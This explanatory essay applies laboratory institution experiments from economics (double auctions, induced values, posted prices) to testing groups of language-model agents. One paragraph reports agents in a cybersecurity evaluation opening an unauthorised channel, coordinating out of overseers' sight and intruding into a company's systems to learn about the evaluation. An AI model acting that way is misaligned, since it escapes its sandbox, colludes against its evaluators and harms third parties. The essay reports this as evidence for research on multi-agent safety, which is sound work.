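# Lessons from laboratory experiments on market and voting rules for evaluating groups of AI agents

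## Rules, participants and outcomes: the logic of an institution experiment

Experimental economists set up small markets, auctions and votes in a laboratory and study how people behave in them. One of their standard tools is the institution experiment, where "institution" means the rules of a market or a vote: who may act, when, with what information, and how the actions determine the outcome. The researcher runs the same market under two or more sets of rules, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results. Vernon Smith, the economist most closely associated with the method, received the Nobel Prize in 2002.

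Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on groups of AI agents. A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent built on one is software that sends the model a description of a situation, treats the reply as an action and carries it out. An agent collective is a group of several agents whose joint outcome depends on their interaction, because they trade, vote or draw on a common resource. The agents can be very simple. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran markets in which each trader consists of a shared instruction and its own prompt, which gives the rules, the trading history and that trader's private value or cost.

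### The attribution problem

If a group of agents realises only half of the possible gains from trade, the model may be bad at bargaining, or the prompt may have made it too cautious. The rules may also have failed to bring the right buyer and seller together, in which case a better model would have done no better. The test itself may also be at fault. Chupilkin's software counts a reply it cannot parse as a decision to pass, so the results do not distinguish a formatting error from a refusal to trade.

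Chupilkin observes that researchers tend to attribute such an outcome to the model, the prompt, the persona or the payoffs, and to treat the rules as background. Safety testing has a similar problem, because most multi-agent benchmarks change the scenario and the agents together. Chen (2026) points out in *Institutional Red-Teaming* that this makes it impossible to separate failures caused by the rules from failures caused by the agents. According to *House Rules*, a paper on markets in which language-model agents trade code, most evaluations test single agents on cooperative tasks.

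*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation. Törnberg takes this as evidence that collective outcomes depend on more than the individual agents, which seems right. But the incident involved only one population under one set of arrangements, so it can't show on its own how much the models, the open channel and the evaluation's scoring were each to blame.

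### Environment, institution, behaviour, performance

Smith handled the equivalent problem with people by dividing every experiment into environment, institution and behaviour. The environment is everything in place before the rules apply: the number of participants, their values and costs, and their private information. The institution is the rules. Behaviour is what the participants then do, which *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (Smith, 2002) describes as the messages they choose given the environment and the institution. The experimenter sets the environment and the institution and leaves behaviour to the participants.

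Wellford (1993) divides the institution further into four parts in *Antitrust*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. The first is a language, which consists of the messages participants may send. The second is a rule that turns those messages into an allocation of goods, and the third is a rule that sets what each participant pays or receives. The fourth is a group of rules for how the process starts, proceeds and stops. In an English auction, a message is a bid higher than the standing bid. The auction stops when nobody will bid higher, and the last bidder gets the object and pays the amount they bid.

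Let *e* be the environment and *I* the institution. Participant *i* knows only a private part of the environment, eᵢ, and sends the message mᵢ = bᵢ(eᵢ, I), where bᵢ describes how that participant behaves. The institution turns all the messages into an outcome, x = h(m₁, …, mₙ; I). Performance, P(x, e), compares that outcome with the best one the environment allows. A new rule can change the outcome even if participants send the same messages as before, and it can also change the messages they send. A rule-only treatment, which changes the institution but keeps the environment and the participant pool the same, measures the two effects together.

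Measuring performance requires a benchmark, which is much easier to establish in the laboratory than in the field. Outsiders rarely know a firm's true costs, so they can interpret almost any price in several ways. Wellford repeats the economist Ronald Coase's complaint that judges in antitrust cases saw monopoly when prices rose, predatory pricing when they fell, and tacit collusion when they stayed the same. An experimenter who assigns the costs knows what the competitive price would be and can measure how far the actual price is from it.

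Participants can still distort the comparison because they differ in skill, patience and knowledge that the experimenter cannot observe. If the more skilled traders happen to end up under one set of rules, those rules will look better than they are. The experimenter can put the same people through both sets of rules, but they will carry what they learned in the first into the second. Alternatively, the experimenter can draw everyone from one pool and assign them to the rules at random. Any single group may still be unusually skilled, but such differences average out over enough groups. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) argues that economists can then reject the idea that the result depends on the particular researcher and subjects by having other laboratories repeat the experiment with their own participants.

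With language models the experimenter can go further and put the same model into every market with no memory of the previous one, which is impossible with people. The prompt weakens this control somewhat. In a human laboratory, as Wellford notes, participants learn the institution's rules through written instructions. A model's prompt contains those rules, but also the private value, which belongs to the environment, and the author's tone and framing. Rewriting a prompt may change any of these.

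### A market with eight traders

One small market, which Chupilkin gave to language models under five different sets of rules, is enough to show how the benchmarks work. Four buyers each want one unit of a good, and a unit is worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to them respectively. Four sellers each have one unit to sell, at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. A buyer who trades earns the value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the cost. Anyone who does not trade earns nothing. (With people, the experimenter induces these values and costs by paying participants according to what they earn in the market. Chupilkin's models received no pay, only instructions that stated the payoff rules.)

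When a buyer with value *v* trades with a seller with cost *c* at price *p*, their joint gain is (v − p) + (p − c) = v − c. The price drops out. It divides the gain between the two of them and has no effect on its size, so the largest possible total depends only on who trades. To find it, rank the buyers from the highest value down and the sellers from the lowest cost up, and match them in that order:

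| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain from the trade | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 45 | 45 | 115 |
| 70 | 65 | 5 | 120 |
| 50 | 85 | −35 | 85 |

The total gains from trade peak at 120 after three trades. A fourth trade would reduce them by 35, because the buyer values the good at 50 and the seller's cost is 85.

Competitive equilibrium is the price and quantity at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell. At a price of 60, three buyers want a unit but only two sellers can supply one without a loss. At 80, three sellers would sell but only two buyers would buy. Supply and demand match at three units for any price from 65, the third seller's cost, to 70, the third buyer's value. The price within that range determines how buyers and sellers split the gains from trade. At 65, the buyers earn a total of 65 and the sellers 55, while at 70 the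 buyers earn 50 and the sellers 70.

Allocative efficiency is the gains from trade that the group achieves, as a share of the largest gains possible, here 120. If one of the three efficient trades fails to happen, the damage depends heavily on which one:

| What happens | Trades | Gains | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three efficient trades | 3 | 120 | 100% |
| The 70 buyer and the 65 seller miss out | 2 | 115 | 95.8% |
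| The 90 buyer and the 45 seller miss out | 2 | 75 | 62.5% |
| The 100 buyer and the 30 seller miss out | 2 | 50 | 41.7% |
| All eight traders trade | 4 | 85 | 70.8% |

So the number of trades is a poor guide to efficiency, and prices can be just as misleading. Suppose the 90 buyer trades with the 85 seller, the 70 buyer with the 65 seller and the 50 buyer with the 45 seller, each pair splitting the difference. Nobody loses money, the number of trades is the efficient three, and the average price is 67.5, in the middle of the equilibrium band. But the gains are only 15 out of a possible 120, an efficiency of 12.5%.

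Three or four buyers and as many sellers are enough for supply and demand to be meaningful in a wide range of environments, as Smith said in his Nobel lecture. Economists used to think eight traders were too few, but laboratory results changed their minds.

### Chamberlin's classroom and Smith's redesign

The method began with an experiment meant to discredit the theory of competitive equilibrium. In 1948 the Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin published the results of 46 classroom markets. He gave each student a card with a buyer's value or a seller's cost, and the students walked around the room and haggled in pairs while each price was posted on a blackboard. According to a standard handbook quoted in *Chamberlin vs. Smith in Roth (1995)* (Yasuda, 2016), the number of trades exceeded the equilibrium quantity in 42 markets and equalled it in the other four, while the average price was below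 equilibrium in 39. Chamberlin concluded that real traders, who do not know where the equilibrium lies, cannot be expected to find it.

The last row of the table above shows how a market can produce too many trades. If the 100 buyer meets the 85 seller, the 90 buyer the 65 seller, the 70 buyer the 45 seller and the 50 buyer the 30 seller, every pair can trade profitably, but the four trades together yield only 85. Bergstrom (2004), in *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture*, proved that in markets of this kind with a single equilibrium quantity, traders who continue until no profitable deal remains make at least as many trades as in equilibrium. Bergstrom also found a footnote in which Chamberlin admits that in four or five of the markets he recorded a last profitable trade that had not happened. Chamberlin's finding that trade never fell short of the equilibrium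 quantity was therefore partly his own doing. In later classroom markets without that practice, Bergstrom and a co-author saw trade fall short a few times.

Smith had taken part in Chamberlin's exercise as a graduate student, when the students generally thought it was silly. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) reprints his account of lying awake one night in 1955 and realising that an experiment meant to show that equilibrium is out of reach should use the rules most favourable to reaching it, because a failure under other rules would show little. Smith made two changes. Buyers and sellers would call out their offers to the whole room, as on a stock exchange, and anyone could accept, an arrangement now called the continuous double auction. The market would also reopen for several trading "days" with the same values and costs, so that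 traders could learn from experience.

In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962), the experimenter randomly split the group into buyers and sellers and gave each person a card that no one else saw. In most of the markets, prices moved towards the predicted equilibrium. Smith did not believe the result at first, and repeated the experiment with another class and different supply and demand schedules.

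Comparing Chamberlin's experiment with Smith's, however, doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the number of trading periods, the students and the values on the cards changed along with the way of making offers. Smith's markets show that ordinary people with only private information can reach a competitive equilibrium, but not whether the public offers or the repetition caused this. Smith suspected that the repetition was essential. Isolating the effect of the offer rules requires changing only those rules, which Smith set out to do in a paper two years later.

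### Testing the model inside its institution

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, argues for bringing this way of thinking into AI safety. It was presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. AI agents increasingly share resources that can run out or degrade, such as computing power, public databases and open-source code. Even if each agent is well aligned in the usual sense and responds to its user as it should, the group can still exhaust a resource, or each agent can leave its upkeep to the others. The paper therefore calls on researchers to evaluate what it terms the "model-in-institution". It concentrates on sanctions because they give rules consequences, but it does not call for more punishment, and it holds that sanctions must also be intelligible, proportionate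 and reversible. Its research agenda would vary the model, the task, the resource, the make-up of the group, the means of enforcement and the ways of repairing a breakdown.

This is an argument and a research plan, and the evidence must come from other sources. The main question is whether a model's conduct under one set of rules predicts its conduct under another. If the safest model stayed the safest under every set of rules, developers could test each model once and ignore the institution.

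In Chen's experiment, three agents running on the same model hold private resources and decide how much to give to a common fund. If the fund falls short of a threshold, a rule determines who drops out. Changing only that rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points within each of the seven models tested. It also changed how the models ranked. When the rule removed the richest agent, groups running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost 9% of their members, the best result of the seven. When it removed the poorest, they lost 48%, the second worst. Groups running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead lost fewer members when the poorest agent was removed, 46% compared with 58% under the other rule. Neither the rules nor the models can be ranked by safety here without specifying the other.

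That is good evidence for the position paper's main claim, at least in one stylised game with models that are no longer the newest. It also shows how much testing the programme would need. Chen needed 33,924 games to cover seven models, five versions of a single rule and 228 combinations of resources and threshold, all with groups of three. Törnberg proposes a similar programme, in which matched populations of agents work under alternative rules, and warns that principles drawn from human institutions may not carry over to agents that can be copied or replaced at will. Each such principle would need its own test, on more than one model.

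## Giving every participant a known goal

The efficiency figures for the eight-trader market assume that every trader pursues the goal the experimenter assigned. Suppose the buyer with a value of 90 rejects a profitable price because it seems unfair, and neither that buyer nor the seller with a cost of 45 trades. Efficiency drops to 62.5%, and an experimenter who knows only the assigned values will blame the market's rules for a loss caused by the buyer's sense of fairness.

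Paying participants for what they earn in the market guards against this. Smith called a goal created this way an induced value. He worked out the idea in seminars at Purdue University in the 1960s and published it in *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976).

### Why the buyer's own taste for money drops out

An experimenter promises a buyer $10 for the first token, $7 for the second and $4 for the third. The tokens are worthless outside the laboratory. If they cost $5 each, the buyer earns $5 by buying one, $7 by buying two and $6 by buying three. Anyone who prefers more money to less will buy two, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how much the buyer enjoys each extra dollar.

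Smith gives the general version in his 1980 paper. The buyer redeems *q* units for R(q), pays a price *p* for each and keeps R(q) − pq. Let U be the buyer's utility for money, which nobody else can observe. The buyer chooses *q* to maximise

U[R(q) − pq].

At the best quantity, a small change in *q* makes no difference to this, so its derivative is zero:

U′[R(q) − pq] × [R′(q) − p] = 0.

If the buyer always prefers more money, the first factor, U′, is positive, so the second must be zero and R′(q) = p. The buyer therefore keeps buying until the redemption value of the next unit has fallen to the price. Demand is q = (R′)⁻¹(p), which depends only on the schedule R that the experimenter wrote. Adding these demands over all buyers gives the market demand curve, and assigned costs produce a supply curve in the same way.

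The same cancellation applies to group decisions. Suppose a participant keeps *y* units of a private good while the group chooses an amount X of a public project, and the experimenter pays the participant V(y, X). The rate at which the participant would give up *y* for more X is the ratio of two marginal utilities. U′ appears in both and cancels, so the ratio depends only on V. The experimenter can also make the project a benefit to some members and a nuisance to others.

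A seller who names a price without knowing whether anyone will accept it is choosing between gambles. The shape of U then affects the price, because a cautious seller will ask for less. Some experimenters therefore pay participants in chances to win a fixed prize, since anyone who maximises expected utility values each extra percentage point of probability equally.

This is less artificial than it may look. Smith points out that shares, futures contracts and money also have value because they give the holder a claim to something else. Investors would have no reason to buy Chrysler stock if it gave them no claim on the company's earnings or assets.

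### What the payments have to satisfy

In the 1976 and 1980 papers and in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982), Smith set out the conditions for this to work. Cox and Sadiraj note in their handbook chapter *Incentives* that Smith credited the last three to the economist Louis Wilde.

| Condition | What must hold | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsatiation | Between two options that differ only in the reward, the participant takes the larger reward | People who have earned enough and stop caring |
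| Saliency | The reward depends on the participant's choices, through rules the participant knows | Choices with nothing riding on them |
| Dominance | The reward outweighs the participant's private costs and pleasures | Boredom, effort and other motives the experimenter can't see |
| Privacy | Participants know only their own payoffs | Envy, generosity and the wish to come first |

According to *Contingent Valuation as an Experimental Science* (Bergstrom and Stoll, 1988), nonsatiation and saliency are enough to create an experimental economy, and dominance and privacy make it a controlled one. A show-up fee, for example, is not salient because participants get it whatever they do (Healy, 2026, *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture slides).

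Smith acknowledged that payment doesn't fully control a trader's goal. Following an auction and making offers takes effort, so a trader's utility, U(M, E), depends on effort E as well as money M. The experimenter sets the gross value of a trade but can't observe its value net of effort, which Smith calls a principle of indeterminacy. He dealt with this in practice by making rewards large relative to the difficulty of the task and paying a small commission on every trade, five cents in two of the markets he describes.

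Participants may also enjoy the game itself. Smith thought this harmless if their enjoyment rises with profit, because it then reinforces the monetary incentive. Concern for other people's rewards is a bigger problem, and experimenters usually address it by keeping payoff information private. Cox and Sadiraj describe a market in which all buyers have the same value, all sellers have the same lower cost, and one side has more units than the other. In competitive equilibrium, the side with fewer units takes the entire gain from trade. When values and costs are private and traders receive small commissions, a continuous double auction still reaches high efficiency. When everyone can see the values and costs, the market has more trouble converging, apparently because people object to such an unequal division.

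The evidence that payment size matters is mixed. In the centipede game, players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or pass and let it grow. Self-interested players who reason backwards from the end should stop at once. In the last fifteen rounds of a three-player version, 72% of exits came at the first move when the top prize was $2,560, compared with only 2.6% when it was $25.60. Yet in a survey of 74 studies that Cox and Sadiraj cite, incentives improved average performance in 22, made no difference in 28 and worsened it in 9. A later review found that the null results came mostly from games and markets. Larger payments also can't help people who have misunderstood the game but are sure they understand it.

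### Grades in place of cash

Rewards other than money can also give participants a known goal. In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) motivated business students at the University of Chicago with points towards their course grade. Each committee of five had to choose a point on a plane by majority vote, and each member scored less the further the committee's choice lay from their own favourite point.

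Students compete for grades, so if those on the same committee were graded against each other, one could gain by making the others do badly, and their preferences would no longer be the ones the experimenters had assigned. Kormendi and Plott borrowed their solution from duplicate bridge, in which players are compared with others who held the same cards at different tables. They ranked each student only against students in the same position on other committees. The top fifth in each position earned two grade points and the next fifth earned one. Members of a committee also had different scoring scales, with a maximum of 6,000,000 for one member and 10,000 for another, which made it hard for them to compare scores or make side deals.

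With these preferences, the core, the set of proposals that no majority prefers to replace, is a single point. The committees' choices were on average 2.2 units from it, while the two most distant favourite proposals were 146 units apart. In earlier experiments by Fiorina and Plott with the same preferences and rules, the average distance was 4.8 units when the cash payments were high and over 20 when they were low.

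The comparison is small, since the paper tabulates only seven majority-rule committees. The students had also been told that their scores would be compared with past and future groups' scores, so pride may have mattered as much as grades. Either way, the duplicate method replaced cash with something else the students already wanted.

### A trader who is paid nothing

A language model told to maximise profit receives neither cash nor grades. Smith's 1980 paper discusses a similar case, in which experimenters tell people to act as if make-believe profits were real. He thought the results could be useful, but were more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task. For language models, these correspond to the prompt writer, the model and the game. The four conditions help identify the source of such variation.

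Saliency is half satisfied, because a prompt can state exactly how trades turn into profit but the model never receives any. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a promised reward could make up for this in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries or the adoption of different policies, and fitted a ranking to the choices. The rankings were coherent enough to predict 94% of choices not used in the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

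A panel of language-model judges, which did not see what was at stake, preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. When the models were simply urged to do well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time, and 25 of the 28 combinations showed a reliable improvement. So the models could write better, and the judges could detect it. The models also responded to the sponsor, since their work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful.

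The rewards in this experiment went to third parties, and writing an essay is a different task from accepting a price, so the result may not carry over to a market. But it suggests that when a model pursues an assigned profit, it does so because of the instruction, and that promising a reward adds little. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar result. It scores how closely a set of choices matches those that would maximise some stable preference, with 1 as a perfect match. Removing all mention of payment from the prompt lowered a GPT model's score on choices about risk by only 0.004.

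Dominance, the requirement that rewards outweigh effort and other motives, is harder to achieve with models. An experimenter can pay people more, but can only write a larger number for a model, and the effects are erratic. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, raised the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 and saw no change in the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, a Qwen model became substantially less consistent as the stakes grew. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how much the models cooperated, often in opposite directions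 for different models. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, which is hard to explain as a response to incentives. An experimenter who gives traders values of 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 90 and 70 may therefore get different behaviour, even though economists would consider the two markets the same.

A stated payoff more likely has to overcome a model's trained habits than a dislike of effort, since there is no sign that models find trading tiresome. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a set of games that 112 people had played in an earlier study. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In the version that rewarded defection most, a second player whose partner had cooperated got 45 points for cooperating and 90 for defecting. People cooperated 15% of the time and GPT-4o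 90%. In the version that rewarded defection least, with 75 points for cooperating and 80 for defecting, people cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-4o 98%. People responded to the payoffs, while GPT-4o mostly followed a fixed rule of returning cooperation.

GPT-4o also gave up points to reject an unequal deal, and did so more often than people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide the points and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. GPT-4o rejected an offer of 15 points out of 100 46% of the time, compared with 19% for people, even though rejecting it left both players with 10.

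These prompts asked GPT-4o to take part in an experiment and earn points, but not to earn as many as it could, so its generosity did not violate its instructions. Chen, Hansen and Lu report in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that telling the model to be purely self-interested shifted its average behaviour modestly but still did not make it respond to the payoffs. Without that instruction, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which are trained to reason before answering, almost never cooperated in the same games and accepted unequal offers, as a pure payoff maximiser would. Two markets with identical prompts could therefore have participants with quite different goals if one ran on GPT-4o and the other on o4-mini.

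GPT-4o's choice of 45 points over 90 does not violate nonsatiation, because the other player's payoff also changed. A test of nonsatiation must offer options that differ only in the model's own reward. Such a test is easy to set up and is the natural starting point for a pre-test.

Privacy is the one condition that is easier to meet with models than with people, because software controls what goes into each prompt and an agent can't glance at its neighbour's card. Lu and colleagues deliberately let agents see each other's payoffs, since concern for others' payoffs can't be studied while those payoffs are hidden. Their results may therefore exaggerate how generous GPT-4o would be in a market with private values, where it couldn't tell who was ahead. Running the same market twice, first with the values hidden and then with them shown, would show whether they do.

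### Screening, estimating and training

If payment isn't available, an experimenter can check whether a model already acts on assigned payoffs. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes such a test, given before two experiments in which three agents, all running on one model, bargained over a joint plan. The model made 24 decisions. In twelve it had to pick the plan that gave its own group the most points, and in the other twelve it cast a deciding vote. To qualify, it had to answer at least 23 correctly and reject all six offers that would have lost its group points. Qwen3-Next-80B qualified with 23, making one mistake in picking plans. A smaller model with 30 billion parameters scored 22 and did not qualify.

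A test of 24 questions can't reliably separate candidates with similar accuracy. If each answer is independent, a model that is right 90% of the time will score 23 or more in about 29% of attempts, and one that is right 95% of the time will score below 23 in about 34%. More questions would help and would require few extra resources.

The pre-test establishes that the model can read a payoff table and act on it when one step is enough, but not that it will pursue its payoff well in a longer interaction. In the bargaining, the qualified model mostly proposed plans that another party was bound to veto, unless it was shown how many groups each plan would benefit.

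The pre-test only needs to check goals, not skill. Also selecting for bargaining skill would make any set of rules look better than it is. Even screening for goals limits the conclusion to models that pass the screen. Experiments with people have a milder form of this problem, because paid studies may attract people who care more than most about money.

Another option is to accept whatever goals a model has and measure them. Lu and colleagues fitted GPT-4o's choices to a formula that an earlier study had used for people:

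utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player followed the same strategy − α × shortfall − β × lead.

The shortfall is how far the player ends up behind the other player, and the lead is how far ahead, so α measures envy and β measures guilt. κ is the weight on a moral rule, inspired by Kant, to act as one would want everyone to act. All the payoffs are averages over what the player expects the other to do.

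GPT-4o's guilt parameter (β) was estimated at 0.61, compared with 0.24 for the average person. When a player gives one point to someone who is well behind, the giver loses a point and the lead narrows by two. Ignoring the small moral term, the giver's utility changes by −1 + 2β, which is a gain of 0.22 for GPT-4o and a loss of 0.52 for the average person. A trader with GPT-4o's estimated preferences would rather give money away than stay ahead, whatever profit its prompt assigned.

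The other estimates are less certain. Lu and colleagues put GPT-4o's envy at 0.035, far below the human 0.16. Chen and colleagues, describing the same design of fifty sessions with eighteen scenarios each, give 0.18 for envy and 0.67 for guilt. Both papers report high guilt, but whether the model is less envious than people depends on which envy estimate is right. Lu and colleagues also warn that the parameters summarise behaviour within an assumed formula and may not describe anything inside the model.

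Estimates like these let an experimenter work out what a group could achieve, given the preferences its members seem to have. But they don't let the experimenter control those preferences, and they may not hold outside the games that produced them. Zhou and Ackerman's rankings predicted new choices of the same kind very well but had no detectable effect on the models' writing. Chen and colleagues therefore want a profile to predict behaviour in settings that weren't used to estimate it.

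Training comes closest to giving an agent a known goal. Lu and colleagues solved a set of simple games for an agent that cares only about its own payoff, and again for one that also gives weight to the Kantian rule. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o (continued its training) on the solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, a few hundred examples were enough to shift the agents' estimated preferences towards the intended ones, and each agent's choices fitted its beliefs about the other player better than before.

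The trained goal still did not fully determine behaviour. In a simulated market with two sellers, the self-interested agent charged the competitive price when the prompt emphasised competition and a higher one when the prompt hinted at collusion. Training also changed behaviour outside the games. The Kantian version's score for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules, rose from 0.22 to 0.84. That is good for safety, but it means the experimenter has changed the participant in more ways than intended. If the experiment is meant to test how a set of rules works with the models that companies actually deploy, training away those models' habits removes part of what it should measure.

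Chen and colleagues propose that any certificate of a model's behaviour should lapse when the model, its prompt, its tools or its area of use changes. With language models, a treatment that changes only the rules always changes the prompt too, so by that standard the experimenter has to check the agents' goals separately under each set of rules.

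## Changing only the market rules: experiments with people

Once participants have known goals, an experimenter can change one rule of their market, such as who may name a price, and measure what happens. To isolate the effect of that rule, the experimenter gives every group the same schedule of values and costs, and randomly assigns people from one pool to a set of rules and to the role of buyer or seller. Each group trades for several periods with the same cards, because beginners' first prices are a poor guide to where a market will settle.

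One complete run with one group is a session. Traders in a session react to each other's prices, so a session with a hundred trades is closer to one observation than to a hundred. In the earlier notation, where performance P depends on the environment *e* and the institution, the effect of replacing rule A with rule B is

τ(e) = average P over sessions under B − average P over sessions under A.

Random assignment makes this difference a fair estimate for the environment *e* that the experimenter chose. It gives no guarantee about any other environment.

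### Smith's double auction and the measure of dispersion

In the first market Smith reported in 1962, eleven buyers held cards with values from $3.25 down to $0.75, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had costs of the same amounts. Supply and demand crossed at a price of $2.00 and six trades. A buyer and a seller who agreed on a price dropped out until the next period.

To measure how close prices came to equilibrium, Smith computed a coefficient of convergence, alpha:

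α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀.

P₀ is the equilibrium price, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of prices around P₀, not around their own average. In one session that later researchers used as a benchmark, alpha fell from 11.8 to 3.5 over five periods.

| Period | Alpha | σ₀ | Average price | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 24 cents | $1.80 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 16 cents | $1.86 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 10 cents | $2.02 | 5 |
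| 4 | 5.5 | 11 cents | $2.03 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7 cents | $2.03 | 6 |

Because alpha uses the equilibrium price as its centre, it combines two kinds of error:

σ₀² = (spread of prices around their average)² + (average price − P₀)².

In the first period σ₀ was about 24 cents, because the average price was 20 cents too low and prices varied by about 13 cents around that average. By the fifth period σ₀ was 7 cents, and very little of that came from error in the average price.

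Alpha measures only prices, so it can miss a loss of efficiency. In the fourth period, a buyer and a seller who should have stayed out of the market both traded. Given the range of prices in this session, they must have been the buyer with a value of $1.75 and the seller with a cost of $2.25. Their trades cost the group 50 cents out of a possible $7.50, which lowered efficiency to 93.3%, yet alpha barely moved. In the fifth period, exactly the right six buyers and six sellers traded, and efficiency was 100%.

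Smith ran ten such tests, but they are hard to compare with one another because most used different schedules and some used different people. A class of graduate students in economic theory got alpha down to 0.6, lower than any other group, but no other group used the same schedule. In another test every seller had a cost of $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price, and the average price stuck at $3.32. Smith later tried the same schedules with cash payments, and in the third period every trade took place at $3.10. If the paid market had also used different rules, a researcher could easily have credited the rules with a 22-cent fall that may have come from the payments.

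### Who may name a price

One of the ten tests did change the rules. For four periods only sellers could call out prices, and buyers could only accept or refuse. Smith expected this to keep prices above the equilibrium of $2.25, and early in the first period five buyers did pay between $2.69 and $2.80. The remaining sellers then undercut one another until the price reached $2.00. The buyers who had paid more saw this and refused high offers from then on, and the average prices in the next three periods were $2.20, $2.12 and $2.12. When Smith let buyers make offers as well, the average rose to $2.23 and then $2.29.

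Smith suggested that a market where only sellers announce prices tends to favour buyers. The cards and the people stayed the same throughout, as they should in a test of the rule alone. But there was only one group, and it had already practised for four periods under the old rule, so prices might have climbed back towards $2.25 even without the change. A second group that started with the two-sided rule and then switched to the seller-only rule would have helped to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of practice.

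In 1964 Smith returned to the question with separate groups and paid them cash. Some groups allowed only sellers to make offers, some only buyers, and some both (a double auction). Prices tended to be highest when only buyers could make offers and lowest when only sellers could, so the side that could not make offers did better. Bergstrom notes that the price differences were statistically significant but not large, and that the one-sided markets were as efficient as the double auctions. The rule therefore changed how buyers and sellers divided the gains but left the total about the same. Smith ran only six sessions across the three rules, which is thin evidence by later standards, though the direction of the effect agrees with the 1962 test.

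### Posted prices

In Smith's one-sided markets, a seller whose offer nobody accepted could shout a lower one a moment later. In a posted-offer market, which is closer to how most shops work, each seller sets a price at the start of the period and has to keep it until the next period. Buyers then take turns, in random order, buying what they want at the displayed prices until sellers run out of stock.

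Plott and Smith (1978), in *An Experimental Examination of Two Exchange Institutions*, studied this difference by having buyers make bids orally during trading under one rule and post them under the other. Traders knew only their own values or costs and received a small commission on each trade. Prices and quantities moved towards the competitive level much more slowly when buyers posted their bids. Buyers can raise a failed oral bid at once, but must wait until the next period to raise a posted one.

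Ketcham, Smith and Williams (1984), in *A Comparison of Posted-Offer and Double-Auction Pricing Institutions*, had sellers post prices on a computer network and compared the results with double auctions. They used two sets of supply and demand schedules and also varied participants' experience with the trading rules. Prices tended to be higher and efficiency lower with posted offers.

Sellers can gain from this at the buyers' expense. In the eight-trader market from the first section, the buyers' values are 100, 90, 70 and 50 and the sellers' costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. At a price of 67.5, all three efficient trades happen, and the buyers earn 57.5 in total and the sellers 62.5. If the price is instead 80 and only the two sellers with the lowest costs and the two buyers with the highest values trade, the buyers' earnings fall to 30 and the sellers' rise to 85. Most of what the buyers lose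 goes to the sellers, and the group loses only the 5 that the third trade would have produced. A high price can therefore hurt buyers badly while barely reducing efficiency.

This is the reverse of what Smith found when sellers called out their offers. Only sellers name prices in both cases, but in Smith's experiment they could cut a price within the period, and here they can't. Knowing that sellers set the prices is therefore not enough to predict who benefits.

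The same eight traders show why a seller might post a high price in the first place. Suppose the sellers with costs of 30 and 45 post 67.5, and the seller with a cost of 65 is deciding what to do. Matching their price earns 2.5. Three buyers want a unit at 67.5, however, and the other two sellers have only two units between them, so one buyer will come too late for a cheap one. With a random queue, the chance is two in three that the late buyer is the one with a value of 100 or 90, who would still gain by paying 84. (The remaining seller, whose cost is 85, can't undercut that.) The expected profit from posting 84 is

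⅔ × (84 − 65) ≈ 12.7,

about five times the profit from matching. If the buyers came in order of value instead, the late buyer would always be the one who values the good at 70. Posting 84 would then earn nothing.

The order in which buyers shop may therefore be partly responsible for high posted prices. Collins, James and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Attainment of Equilibrium via Marshallian Path Adjustment* by changing only that order. Each group had five sellers with identical costs and five buyers with values of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and stayed together for 96 rounds. Sellers who chose to produce a unit paid for it before posting a price. In some sessions the buyers with the highest values went first, and in others the order was random. Because people sometimes refuse a profitable offer, the researchers also ran both versions with software buyers that accepted any offer on which they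 would not lose money.

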